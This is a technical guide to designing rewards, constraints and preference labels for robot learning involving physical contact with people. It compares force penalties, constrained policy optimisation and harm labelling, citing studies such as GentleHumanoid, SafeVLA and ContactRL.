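Using **separate values for each body region** makes the reward match the contact limits. A builder can divide the measured force by the limit for the part touched, do the same for pressure, and penalise the larger ratio. Under DGUV's clamping limits, 100 N is 0.71 times the limit for the chest but 1.54 times the limit for the face, whereas a penalty in plain newtons would treat the two alike. This method requires a simulated person with labelled body parts and a policy whose inputs show where the person's face is, because a policy can't learn to avoid something it can't detect.

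A penalty on **speed near people** guides the robot throughout the approach. The builder can set a permitted speed for each distance and deduct points for exceeding it. For a 12-kilogram arm close to a palm resting on a bench, for example, the permitted speed might be the 0.30 m/s from the collision model. Mulkana and colleagues' proximity term is weaker because it gives more reward for long steps far from the hand but never deducts points for long steps close to it.

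### Hugs and handshakes

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, gave the force penalty a minor role. They trained a Unitree G1 to move as if springs pulled its hands, elbows and shoulders towards the intended pose. Each spring's pull is capped at a limit that varied between 5 and 15 N in training and that the operator can change during use. Other simulated springs push and pull on the arms as a person might. Most of the contact-related reward is for moving as this model predicts, which means giving way when someone pushes harder than the cap.

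The penalty is a fixed deduction with a weight of 6 that starts 10 N above the cap. With the cap set at 10 N, a force of 19 N incurs no penalty, and a force of 21 N incurs the same penalty as one of 200 N. Lu and colleagues added the 10 N margin so that the policy wouldn't become too cautious. The flat penalty makes sense as a backstop for a robot that has already learned to give way. On its own, it would give a robot that had exceeded the margin no incentive to press less hard unless it could bring the force back within the margin.

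The researchers derived the range of 5 to 15 N from pressure. A force of 15 N on 0.25 cm² is 60 N/cm², half the limit for the chest. Spread over 16 cm², a more realistic area for a hug, 5 to 15 N gives 3 to 9 kilopascals. They cite measurements of children's hugs, in which soft hugs stayed below 7 kilopascals and strong ones reached about 18. The range is safe only for the areas assumed, because 15 N on an edge smaller than about 0.12 cm² would exceed the chest limit.

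In simulation, the team pulled on the robot during a hug as if someone were trying to break free. The force at the robot's hand settled at around 10 N with the new policy and above 20 N with a policy trained without any pushes. It exceeded 13 N with a policy trained to withstand pushes of up to 30 N. At the elbow and shoulder, the force stayed at about 7 to 10 N with the new policy and reached 15 to 20 N with the other two.

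On the real robot, the researchers pulled the wrist with a force gauge to measure the force needed to move the arm. The peak was 24.6 N with the policy trained without pushes and 51.1 N with the one trained to withstand them. With the new policy set to 10 N, the arm gave way at around that force in different postures. Rewarding a humanoid for keeping its pose when pushed can therefore make it harder for a person to get out of its arms.

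The team also had the robot hug a mannequin wearing a pad with 40 pressure sensors. The new policy kept the force bounded whether the mannequin was correctly placed or deliberately misaligned, while the older policies produced higher peaks or couldn't complete the hug. Participants of different builds tried the hug too, and the paper describes the motions as comfortable, but the pressure measurements come from the mannequin. In real use the force sometimes exceeded the setting by 1 to 3 N. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that springs don't reproduce friction or the way human tissue deforms.

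The same force range is less suitable for lifting. The paper shows the robot helping someone stand up, but six links capped at 15 N each could pull with at most 90 N, less than half the force needed to carry a third of a 60-kilogram woman's weight. This robot can steady her, but one that has to carry part of her weight needs a higher cap, and the builder can't justify that cap by comparing it with children's hugs.

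Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, used a comfort band to train a G1 to hug, shake hands, link arms, give high-fives and pat people on the back. In training, the robot touches a simulated person with a solid body, so each touch produces a force. Labels taken from recordings of two people indicate which parts of the arms should touch the partner, and when. For each of these parts, the force term is

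- 1, if F is between 5 and 50 N
- exp(−0.5 × (5 − F)), if F is below 5 N
- exp(−0.05 × (F − 50)), if F is above 50 N
- −0.005 × F, if the part shouldn't be touching anyone and F is above 5 N.

The third line is never negative. The robot earns 0.08 for an expected contact at 100 N, the same as for not touching the person, and more for an expected contact below 100 N.

The force term also has a small weight of 0.5, compared with 5 for touching the right place and 3 for approaching from the right direction. Both larger terms can reach their full value at any force above 1 N. A single well-placed contact therefore scores up to 8.5 points per step at 30 N and 8.0 at 300 N, so excess force reduces the reward by at most about 6%.

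The table shows the weighted values of the force terms in the three rewards. The rewards use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Force | Mulkana and colleagues | Lu and colleagues, set to 10 N | Shibata and colleagues, expected contact | Shibata and colleagues, unexpected contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10 N | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
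| 30 N | 40 | −6 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| 50 N | 0 | −6 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 100 N | −100 | −6 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| 300 N | −500 | −6 | About 0 | −0.75 |

The robot may still be gentle, because the reward also penalises motor torque and departures from the recorded motion, and neither penalty encourages a crushing hug. Shibata and colleagues say that the force term leads to gentle, bounded contact, but their experiments measure where the robot touches, not how hard. They also didn't test removing only the force term. When they replaced the detailed contact reward, including the force band, with a simpler one, the robot achieved 31% of the intended hug contacts, down from 53%. This supports rewarding contact if the aim is to get contact, but it isn't evidence about safety.

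The robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with a real person. A handshake counted as a success if the robot responded and brought its hand within about 15 centimetres of the partner's, so a trial could succeed without any touch. Stopping safely when the partner pulls away is left for future work, a serious gap for a robot that hugs people.

### How contact rewards fail

A robot penalized for impacts can learn to **freeze**. When Huang and colleagues added only an impact penalty to the task reward, their policies reliably learned to avoid all contact. The robot incurred the penalty many times before it first completed the task, so it learned to avoid touching things before it could learn that touching them correctly earned a reward.

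When a robot learns to freeze, its success rate falls, more of its attempts run out of time and its contact forces drop close to zero. A table that lists only force violations would rank this robot as the safest, even though it is unsafe to freeze when the woman it is helping is halfway out of her chair.

Huang and colleagues solved the problem by giving the robot a small extra reward when it wrongly predicted the impact penalty, mainly for light impacts, which encouraged it to explore gentle contact. Where people are nearby, such exploration should happen in simulation. A builder can also introduce the penalty gradually after the policy has learned the task, but training must then correct the rough behavior the policy has already learned.

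The opposite failure is **gentle but needless contact**. As printed, Mulkana and colleagues' reward gives 500 points for grasping the screw without touching the palm and 580 for grasping it while pressing on the palm with 10 N. These totals leave out the jerk and proximity terms. Any touch below 50 N scores better than none because the force term is positive in that range. A comfort band can have the same effect if the robot gets points at every step while it stays in contact. A home robot trained this way might rest its hand on someone's shoulder when its task doesn't require it.

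The builder can't detect unneeded contact from peak force, because each touch is light. They have to count the contacts, measure how long they last, and compare both with what the task requires. The remedy is to cap the force term at zero for any contact the task doesn't need.

Penalising force in one place can also lead to **force on a link without a sensor**. A sensor in the wrist doesn't register an elbow pressing on someone's ribs. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) describes testing such contact on an arm trained to wipe ink off a surface. The researchers placed an unfamiliar piece of black foam in view, which sent the arm off course, and held a plastic bottle where the arm would hit it. With the baseline method, the arm crushed the bottle and pressed about three times as hard as it did with a method that made the whole arm yield.

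Shibata and colleagues' force term covers the robot's wrists, elbows and shoulders but not its chest, so the robot could press its chest against someone without any deduction from that term. Yet a third of the contacts in the hugs they labelled by hand involved the torso or pelvis of the person whose role the robot takes. The term also uses the force on the robot's link regardless of where on the person that force acts. A wrist that presses on the neck instead of the back can still earn the full force reward, although it loses points for being in the wrong place.

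A simulator can report the force on every link, so the builder can detect this failure by comparing the total force on the person with the force that the reward counts. If the counted force falls during training but the total doesn't, the policy has moved the load elsewhere. The direction of the force needs the same check. Mulkana and colleagues penalise only the push at right angles to the palm, so scraping a gripper along the skin incurs no penalty. On a real arm, motor torques that the wrist force doesn't explain can indicate that another part of the arm is touching something.

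Finally, the policy may learn to be gentle only with **a simulated hand that is a flat plate**, which has no fingers or thumb for the gripper to pinch or catch. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the simulation can closely match a real hand if its mass and friction are right. But the collision model also depends on tissue stiffness and whether the hand can move. With the 0.93 kilograms they assign to the arm and gripper, the gripper would hit a hand held against a bench about 1.7 times as hard as it would hit a free 0.5-kilogram plate at the same speed.

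The builder can check for this failure before anyone offers a real hand by varying the simulated one: giving it fingers, tilting it, closing it slightly, resting it on a bench or moving it away at the last moment. If violations jump from 0.2% to several per cent, the policy has learned to approach a plate rather than a hand. The simulation should also continue after the grasp. Mulkana and colleagues end each attempt at the grasp, so their reward does not cover the arm swinging past the worker's face on the way back.

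## Limiting harm with constraints instead of penalties

With a constraint, the builder sets a limit on acceptable hazardous contact instead of a penalty for it. Training then searches for the policy that earns the most reward while staying within that limit.

### A budget for cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

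maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected discounted cost and d is the budget. The cost could be 1 for every step in which the robot exceeds a contact limit, or the number of newtons above that limit.

A constraint's budget stays the same when the reward changes, but under Mulkana and colleagues' penalty, a larger success bonus can outweigh the penalty for more forceful contact. The builder can also set separate budgets for the hand and the face, so that touching hands less often can't make up for a blow to the face.

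If rougher movement earns more reward, the best policy causes as much harm as the budget allows. Discounting also makes later harm count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a blow at step 150 counts only about 22% as much as one at the start. A builder who considers both blows equally bad should add up the harm without discounting.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the price

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a sequence of ordinary ones. It combines reward and cost in one objective,

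J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the current price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + α × (J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size α determines how fast the price changes.

The penalty weight λ rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. Ideally, λ settles at a value that keeps the average cost at the budget, or at zero if the robot would stay within the budget without a penalty.

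*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a vision-language-action model on household tasks in simulation, with λ starting at 0.001 and α set to 0.035. Before training, the model averaged 13.5 violations per attempt on the object-finding task, and the budget was about 2.3. At that rate, the first update would add 0.035 × (13.5 − 2.3), or about 0.39, to λ, the weight on each violation.

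The same α could be far too small for another reward. Suppose a robot exceeds the force limit in 52% of attempts, the budget is 1%, and avoiding a violation requires a detour that lowers the reward by 29 points. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per violation, would rise by only 0.018 per update and take more than 1,600 updates to reach 29. If α is too large, the multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting, the robot becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) criticise Lagrangian training for this oscillation and for its sensitivity to settings.

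A budget of zero works poorly with this method, even though it looks like the safest choice. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. A single unavoidable touch per thousand attempts would keep raising the multiplier until the robot stopped approaching people.

The budget also doesn't protect anyone during training, when the policy may exceed it many times. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration and a need for many trials among the weaknesses of constrained methods that learn without a model of the environment. Such training should therefore take place in simulation.

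### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), applies the cost limit d at each update instead of adjusting a penalty weight over many updates. It uses recent attempts to predict how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the change with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays within d. A second limit, δ, restricts how much the new policy may differ from the old one, because the predictions are reliable only for similar policies.

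Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after such an update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average change in future cost, in any state, from following the new policy's actions instead of the old one's. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is 1,400 × ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the policy could exceed its budget by 14 units. The practical algorithm also only approximates this update, so the proof can't show that a trained robot is safe.

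Starting from an unsafe policy is even harder. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) describes a related method that ignores reward and only reduces cost until the policy is back within its cost limit, and notes that training can get stuck at that limit.

### What an average hides

DGUV's impact limit for the hand is 280 N. If one robot applies 281 N in each of 1,000 contacts, and another stays within the limit 999 times but hits one hand with 1,280 N, both exceed the limit by a total of 1,000 N.

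| Measure | 281 N every time | 1,280 N once |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess | 1 N | 1 N |
| Share of contacts over the limit | 100% | 0.1% |
| Average excess in the worst 1% | 1 N | 100 N |
| Largest excess | 1 N | 1,000 N |

A budget on the average excess treats the two robots as equally safe. Counting violations is worse in this case, because it favours the robot that could break someone's hand.

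The overall violation rate can also be low when the rate for one group of people is high. Suppose a child is present in one attempt in 50. A robot that violates the limit in half of those attempts and in no others has an overall rate of 1%. The builder can prevent this by setting a separate budget for attempts with a child present.

### Per-step, chance and tail limits

**A per-step limit** requires the robot to stay within the contact limit at every moment of every attempt. However, a violation may become unavoidable before the robot touches anyone. For example, a gripper moving at 1 m/s towards a palm 5 cm away will hit the hand if it needs 15 cm to stop.

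Tayal and Nambi therefore train a second network, a safety critic, to estimate

V(s) = max over policies of the lowest γᵗℓ(sₜ) from state s onwards

Here ℓ is the safety margin, for example the contact limit minus the current force. A negative V means that every policy will eventually break the limit. If the critic predicts that the next action leaves a safe way to continue, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training leaves out the task reward and changes the action to improve the critic's estimate.

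In five simulated environments, this method completed an average of 50% of tasks without a violation, compared with 37% for SafeVLA's method. Tayal and Nambi report a 57% lower cost, although their table gives 55% for the summed costs and 47% if each environment counts equally. When they used the same critic as an ordinary penalty in one environment, success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, which supports separating the two objectives. But some cost remained in every environment because the critic is a learned estimate.

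This approach needs a graded margin at every step. When the critic received only a collision flag, a robot arm's success rate fell from 45% to 25%, although its safety cost also fell. But success on a fetching task rose from 49% to 60%.

**A chance constraint** limits the probability of a violation, for instance to one attempt in 1,000. It works with the Lagrangian method if the cost is 1 for an attempt with any violation and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost then equals that probability. Each attempt needs only a yes-or-no record, but it takes about 3,000 attempts in a row without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A chance constraint also doesn't account for severity, so the robot that hits one hand with 1,280 N would satisfy it.

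**A tail-risk measure** accounts for severity. One such measure, conditional value at risk, is the average cost in the worst share of attempts, such as the worst 1%. *TRC* (2023) uses it instead of the expected cost in a method similar to CPO. The training program must record the size of each violation, and most of the data contributes little, since 1,000 attempts contain only ten in the worst 1%. With so few, one more blow of 1,280 N would double the table's figure from 100 N to 200 N. To improve the estimates, the builder can simulate dangerous situations more often, but must then weight the results by how often those situations really occur.

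### SafeVLA: constraints on a large model

The SafeVLA team started with a model that had learned household tasks by imitation. They trained it for 15 million steps on finding or picking up an object and for 25 million on fetching one, in scenes from a collection of 150,000 simulated interiors. Each violation counted as 1 point. The five types of violation, none of which was contact with a person, were getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting objects the robot had seen earlier, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

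The researchers compared their method with training on the task reward alone and with subtracting the costs from the reward as a penalty. The table shows each method's success rate and average number of violations per attempt.

| Training | Find an object | Pick it up | Fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Reward with penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
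| Constraint | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with the task reward alone, the constraint cut total violations by 83.58%. The reported 3.85% gain in success is relative and amounts to about three percentage points. The constraint also did better than every fixed penalty weight the team tried that met the same budget. On the test set, it eliminated attempts with more than ten violations, which a budget on the average number of violations doesn't guarantee.

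The budget has no connection to injury. SafeVLA sets it at 20% of the cost that the task-only method reached. For fetching, that cost was 43.4, so the budget is 8.7, and a robot with eight violations per attempt is within it. When Tayal and Nambi re-tested SafeVLA's method on a navigation task from the same benchmark, the average cost was 1.82, close to the original figure for finding objects, but only 59% of attempts reached the goal without any violation.

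The budget also held only under familiar conditions. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting and materials in the object-finding task, average violations per attempt rose from 1.9 to 3.2, above the budget of 2.3. The choice of training scenes had a larger effect. With simplified one-room scenes that lacked the deliberate hazards, the same constrained training produced 5.0 violations per attempt and 64.5% success, both worse than the results of training with the penalty. A constraint on contact with children will achieve little if the training scenes never include a child running up to the robot.

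The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot and describes its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation, but gives no violation counts for the real robot.

### ContactRL: a penalty beats two constrained methods

Mulkana and colleagues found the opposite when their robot picked objects from a simulated hand. They compared their shaped reward with CPO and with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm they used to train their own policy.

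| Method | Success | Time | Mean force and spread | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.8 ± 29.6 N | 1 |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 7 |

Of the three policies, CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations, so choosing by mean force alone would have selected the most dangerous one. The spread of its forces was about seven times the mean, which suggests many attempts with little or no force and a few very hard blows.

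The paper leaves out details needed to judge whether the comparison is fair: the cost budget for CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, the training length and how the researchers tuned the two methods. A strict budget alone could explain a low success rate. The researchers chose the weights for their own reward from five sets, and it is unclear whether the constrained methods' reward also included the terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand. SAC-Lagrangian's motion was about four times as jerky as the shaped policy's, which would make sense if its reward lacked those terms. If so, the experiment compares a detailed reward with a sparse one and provides little evidence about constraints.

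CPO is also a weak baseline here. It learns only from fresh attempts, whereas SAC reuses old ones, so equal training time would put CPO at a disadvantage. OpenAI found on its *Safety Gym* benchmark that Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO". The SAC-Lagrangian result is more informative, because it had as few violations as the shaped reward but took twice as long and failed far more often.

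The experiment tested one arm on one task, with a flat plate in place of a hand. It shows that a well-designed penalty can produce as few violations as a constrained method when being gentle takes little extra time. A robot lifting someone from a chair faces a harder conflict between limiting force and completing the task, and the experiment doesn't show which method would handle that better.

The results from SafeVLA and ContactRL may be compatible. SafeVLA's penalty was a flat deduction for each violation, so it gave the robot no information about getting close to one. ContactRL's force term changes with every newton, and another term guides the robot's speed before contact. The amount of information in the training signal about how to become safer may matter as much as whether the signal is a penalty or a constraint. Neither team tested a detailed reward together with a constraint.

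### Choosing a method and reading the training curves

A penalty is enough for quantities the builder is willing to trade against task success, such as smoothness or the difference between a 5 N and a 10 N touch. The builder should use a constraint when no amount of extra success would justify more of the quantity, as with force above a contact limit. Most tasks that involve touching people need both a graded penalty to teach a gentle approach and a constraint on how often and how far the robot exceeds the limit. For severe but rare harm, the constraint should apply to the tail of the harm distribution, where the worst outcomes lie.

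For grave hazards, such as dropping someone, no limit on harm set in training is enough on its own. *VLSA* (2025) objects that training like SafeVLA's leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on the model's outputs, so these hazards also need checks that run while the robot moves.

When training goes well, cost falls below the limit early and success keeps improving. In SafeVLA's object-finding task, cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million steps, while the multiplier took much longer to settle. Other patterns suggest a problem with the method or its settings.

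| Pattern during training | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| With a penalty, force rises as success improves | The robot earns more by pressing harder | Add a constraint |
| The multiplier keeps rising and cost stays above the budget | The robot can't detect or avoid the hazard, or the budget is too strict | Check the sensors and scenes, then the budget |
| Cost and multiplier swing up and down together | The multiplier changes too fast | Reduce α |
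| The multiplier stays at zero | The budget is too loose, or hazards are missing from the scenes | Add hazards, then tighten the budget |
| Cost and success collapse together | The robot avoids people altogether | Introduce the constraint gradually and reward gentle contact |
| Average cost is flat but the highest force rises | The budget hides rare blows | Constrain the tail |

A plot of averages doesn't show the last pattern, so the builder should also plot the highest force and the mean of the worst 1% of attempts. The builder should measure both on a fixed set of dangerous test scenes, because otherwise a series of easy scenes can look like progress.

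## Labelling hazards in preference and demonstration data

A limit on accumulated harm works only if the training program can count that harm. A simulator can log every force, but a recording of a real robot may contain only video, so someone has to mark the dangerous moments. If the reward itself is learned from people's judgements, training depends even more on what those people notice.

### How choices become a reward

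Preference learning fits a reward to raters' choices between pairs of clips, A and B. A neural network scores each step, and the scores in a clip add up to its total reward, R. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, train a simulated racing car this way. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters pick A with probability

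p = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward gap between the clips:

R_A − R_B = ln(p/(1 − p))

An even split between raters gives a gap of zero.

Suppose raters compare two clips of a gripper taking a screw from someone's palm. Clip A is faster, but the gripper presses with 200 N instead of 10 N. The hands look the same in both clips. If 80% of raters pick A for its speed, the learned reward puts A ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the network also takes force as an input, it may learn to reward force, because the faster clips have harder presses.

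Perhaps the other 20% picked B because they saw the worker wince. In the formula, their choice only reduces A's lead and doesn't count as a warning.

Even when nearly every rater sees the harm, the formula measures how many raters agree, not how severe the harm is. If 99% prefer a clean handover to one that bruises a finger, the reward gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. The gap is the same if 99% prefer a clean handover to one that breaks a finger, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the bruise to the fracture. If the gaps for speed and harm add up, the faster method earns more reward on average as long as it breaks a finger in fewer than about 30% of handovers, since 0.3 × 4.6 is about 1.39, the gap for speed.

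Comparing the bruise directly with the fracture would give them different rewards, but the size of the gap would still depend on how many raters agreed. If they all agreed, the fit would keep improving as the gap grew, so its final size would depend on when training stopped.

Comparisons also don't show which moment in a clip was dangerous. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different step-by-step rewards can fit the same choices. They therefore penalise large scores and sudden changes between steps. But a blow that lasts a few milliseconds should cause a sudden drop in reward, so a builder using these penalties should check that the reward still drops sharply.

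### Showing raters what the video hides

In *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a simulated arm moving drinks cans. All of them gave safety or efficiency as their top criterion. They couldn't see contact force, but said they would consider it if someone showed it to them. One participant missed a small collision between a can and the table.

The researchers then built a labelling tool that marks collisions in the video and plots the feature in which a clip differs most from the rest. They had 42 people label 105 pairs each, with half the people using the tool and half watching plain videos, and repeated ten pairs to check consistency. People using the tool gave the same answer again 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others, but took 39% longer. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how confident they felt, so a rater's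 confidence is a poor indicator of how consistent their labels are.

Consistent labels can still be wrong, because a rater may overlook the same pinch twice. The tool's plots would also be poorly suited to contact with people. The tool plots force only if it is the clip's most unusual feature, and a hard press isn't unusual if the robot presses too hard in most of the collection. For clips with people in them, the builder should always show the force and the distance to the nearest body part, with the contact limit marked on the force plot.

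Older recordings may have no force data. *TouchAnnotator* (2026) estimates touch from first-person video, but it outputs a relative sensor response, not a calibrated force. It could help a builder find the moments of contact in a large collection, but it can't show whether a gripper pressed with 100 N or 200 N. It is also less accurate when the hand is hidden for long periods, and a gripper picking a screw off a palm hides much of the palm.

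### Asking about harm separately

The builder can ask raters in which clip the robot did the task better and, separately, whether it hurt or endangered anyone. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for language models, separated helpfulness from harm in this way. It fitted a reward to raters' judgements of helpfulness and a cost to their judgements of harm, then limited the cost during training. A robot builder can do the same, so that handing over an object faster can't make up for endangering the person.

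Kazantzidis and colleagues kept a single reward but put safety ahead of preference. Raters first judged whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass, and stated a preference only if both clips were safe.

| Clip A | Clip B | Preference | Label for A | Reward gap that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 | No finite value |
| Safe | Safe | A | 0.75 | 1.1 |
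| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 | 0 |

After 500 comparisons, the car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences, but it scored lower on the driving task than a car whose raters could declare ties but did not answer safety questions. The safety questions added less than a second to each comparison, which took about eight seconds.

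This scheme treats two unsafe clips as equal, so a bruise again ranks the same as a fracture. For a harder track with potholes and other cars, raters named the most severe problem in each pair, and the researchers gave each problem its own label weight. Reducing the weight for hitting other cars from 1 to 0.98 led to more of those collisions. The car also hit slightly more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. One harm can also lead to another near a robot, as when a light shove makes someone fall, so the builder should grade the shove by its likely consequences.

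A robot can learn to act unsafely even if labellers reject every unsafe example, because the learned reward is summed over time and enough progress on the task can outweigh an unsafe moment. Treating safety as a separate cost with its own limit avoids this.

The safety answers also have to be accurate. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car's driving got only somewhat worse. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method failed above an error rate of about 15%. In Lyu and colleagues' study, raters who used plain videos repeated their own answers 79% of the time. If they chose between two answers and made mistakes at random, about 12% of their answers would have been wrong, which is not far below that threshold.

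A second rater disagreed with the first on only 2% of the pairs of driving clips that included an unsafe clip, and on 23% of the other pairs. But these figures exclude the 210 of 600 pairs that at least one rater skipped, often because the case was debatable or the simulated video had glitches. The second rater treated most borderline driving at the road's edge as safe, and the car trained on those labels went near the edge slightly more often. A lenient rater could similarly teach a robot to pass closer to someone's face.

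When raters disagree about whether a clip shows harm, one of them may have noticed something the others missed. A majority vote would discard that observation, so the builder should keep every rater's answer and review any clip that at least one rater marked as harmful.

Nayak and colleagues asked raters to give reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", for their choices in 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road vehicle. With the learned reward at its lower weight, adding reasons raised the share of successful runs from 66.7% to 73.3%, while smoothing the reward without reasons raised it to 75%. The vehicle kept the greatest distance from obstacles when the researchers used both reasons and smoothing. However, the raters explained only why the chosen clip was better. If a rater picks the shorter path even though it passes close to an obstacle, the data don't record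 the danger. A harm label should therefore describe each clip, including the one the rater prefers.

Some preferences can be specified without comparisons. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks, gives each simulated person a preferred range of force and speed, with weights for how much they care about each. The weights divide a fixed amount of reward, so a larger weight on speed leaves less for force. That is reasonable for comfort, but a contact limit shouldn't become weaker because someone cares more about speed.

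### A label record for one clip

A training program can't use a single "unsafe" label to distinguish a robot that pinched a finger from one that swung a knife past someone's neck. A fuller record separates the facts from the judgement. The invented example below describes a clip in which the gripper takes a screw from a worker whose hand is resting on a bench.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
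| Body region | Palm of the weaker hand | Video |
| Contact type | Quasi-static, because the bench stops the hand from moving away | Video |
| Peak force | 110 N, lasting 0.3 seconds, contact area unknown | Wrist sensor |
| Held object | Steel screw, point towards the skin | Video |
| Person's state | Trained adult, watching the arm, flinched | Video and worker |
| Intended? | A light touch was, the hard press wasn't | Task description |
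| Severity | Slight pain, no mark | Worker |
| Near miss | Yes, the point passed about 1 cm from the thumb | Video |
| Rater confidence | Medium, because the gripper hid part of the palm | Rater |

The force is below DGUV's clamping limit of 140 N for the hand. But if the gripper touched less than about 0.42 cm² of skin, the pressure exceeded the palm's limit of 260 N/cm². The record should therefore mark the pressure as unknown. If the field is blank and the training program reads it as zero, the program will treat the missing measurement as evidence of safety.

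Storing the measured force, rather than only a verdict, also means that if the builder later adopts a stricter limit, a program can recheck every clip without asking the raters again.

The worker has to fill in the pain entry, because a rater can only guess from a flinch. A toddler or someone with dementia may not be able to answer, so a caregiver who knows them should review the clip. The "intended" field distinguishes deliberate contact, such as a massage, from accidents, but a massage that hurts should still be labelled as a hazard. The near-miss entry records that the worker could have been cut, even though they felt only slight pain.

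The confidence field helps the builder decide which clips need a second look. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried an automatic check, for which they trained several reward models on answers they trusted. They flagged a new answer if it differed from the models' average prediction or if the models disagreed with each other. The check caught clear oversights, but they tested it only afterwards, on answers they had deliberately corrupted.

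### Learning from people who correct the robot

Someone who pushes a robot's arm away shows what they want without comparing any clips. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bajcsy and colleagues, who treated such pushes as evidence of the person's preferences and updated the reward while the robot was moving. The paper adds corrections in which the person moves an object in the scene instead of pushing the robot. For example, a robot could learn from seeing a grandmother slide her hot tea out of a boy's reach, even though nobody touched the robot.

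When a person steps in is also informative. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, built preference pairs from 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One set of pairs ranks the corrected motion above the robot's planned motion. Another ranks each moment before the correction above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in. The pairs based on the corrected motion were better for working out where the person wanted the object, while those based on timing were better for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.2.

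The timing of people's interventions could mark near misses, because people often step in before anything touches them. But they also step in when a robot is slow or heading for the wrong shelf, so the builder has to ask them why they stepped in. Wang tested the learned values only on these two predictions and hasn't yet used them to train a robot.

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) also recorded the force of corrections. They note that when an operator takes over with a joystick, the force on the robot can jump, and the operator needs a moment to adjust. In their system, the policy keeps running while a person pushes on a handle at the end of the arm. A sensor measures contact forces, and a button marks when each correction starts and ends. After 50 corrected attempts, success at flipping up books and fitting a belt onto pulleys improved by more than 50%, but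 the researchers did not measure harm to people.

The arm behaves roughly like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, so holding it 5 cm off its path takes about 50 N. A researcher gripping a handle can manage that, but it could be too much for a frail person trying to free a hand. If training treats a harder push as a stronger objection, the weakest people will have the least influence on the reward.

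Collecting corrections also puts someone's hands on a moving robot. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the policy and guide the arm by hand. The system resets its target position at that moment to reduce sudden movements, but according to the paper, this doesn't formally guarantee a maximum force. The reward is 1 if a learned classifier judges the task successful and 0 otherwise. A correction that prevents a pinch therefore adds an example of better movement, but the reward still includes no penalty for the pinch.

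### What demonstrations leave out

Careful demonstrators rarely come close to hurting anyone, and builders often delete the recordings in which something went wrong. They do this because imitation learning makes every recorded action more likely, so a recording of a pinched hand would teach the robot to pinch. But deleting the recording may remove the only example of what to avoid.

Preference data can omit failures in the same way. Lyu and colleagues took their clips from a public collection that includes 100 unsuccessful human demonstrations, but kept only successful attempts, 636 in all. Their raters therefore never compared a failed attempt with a successful one.

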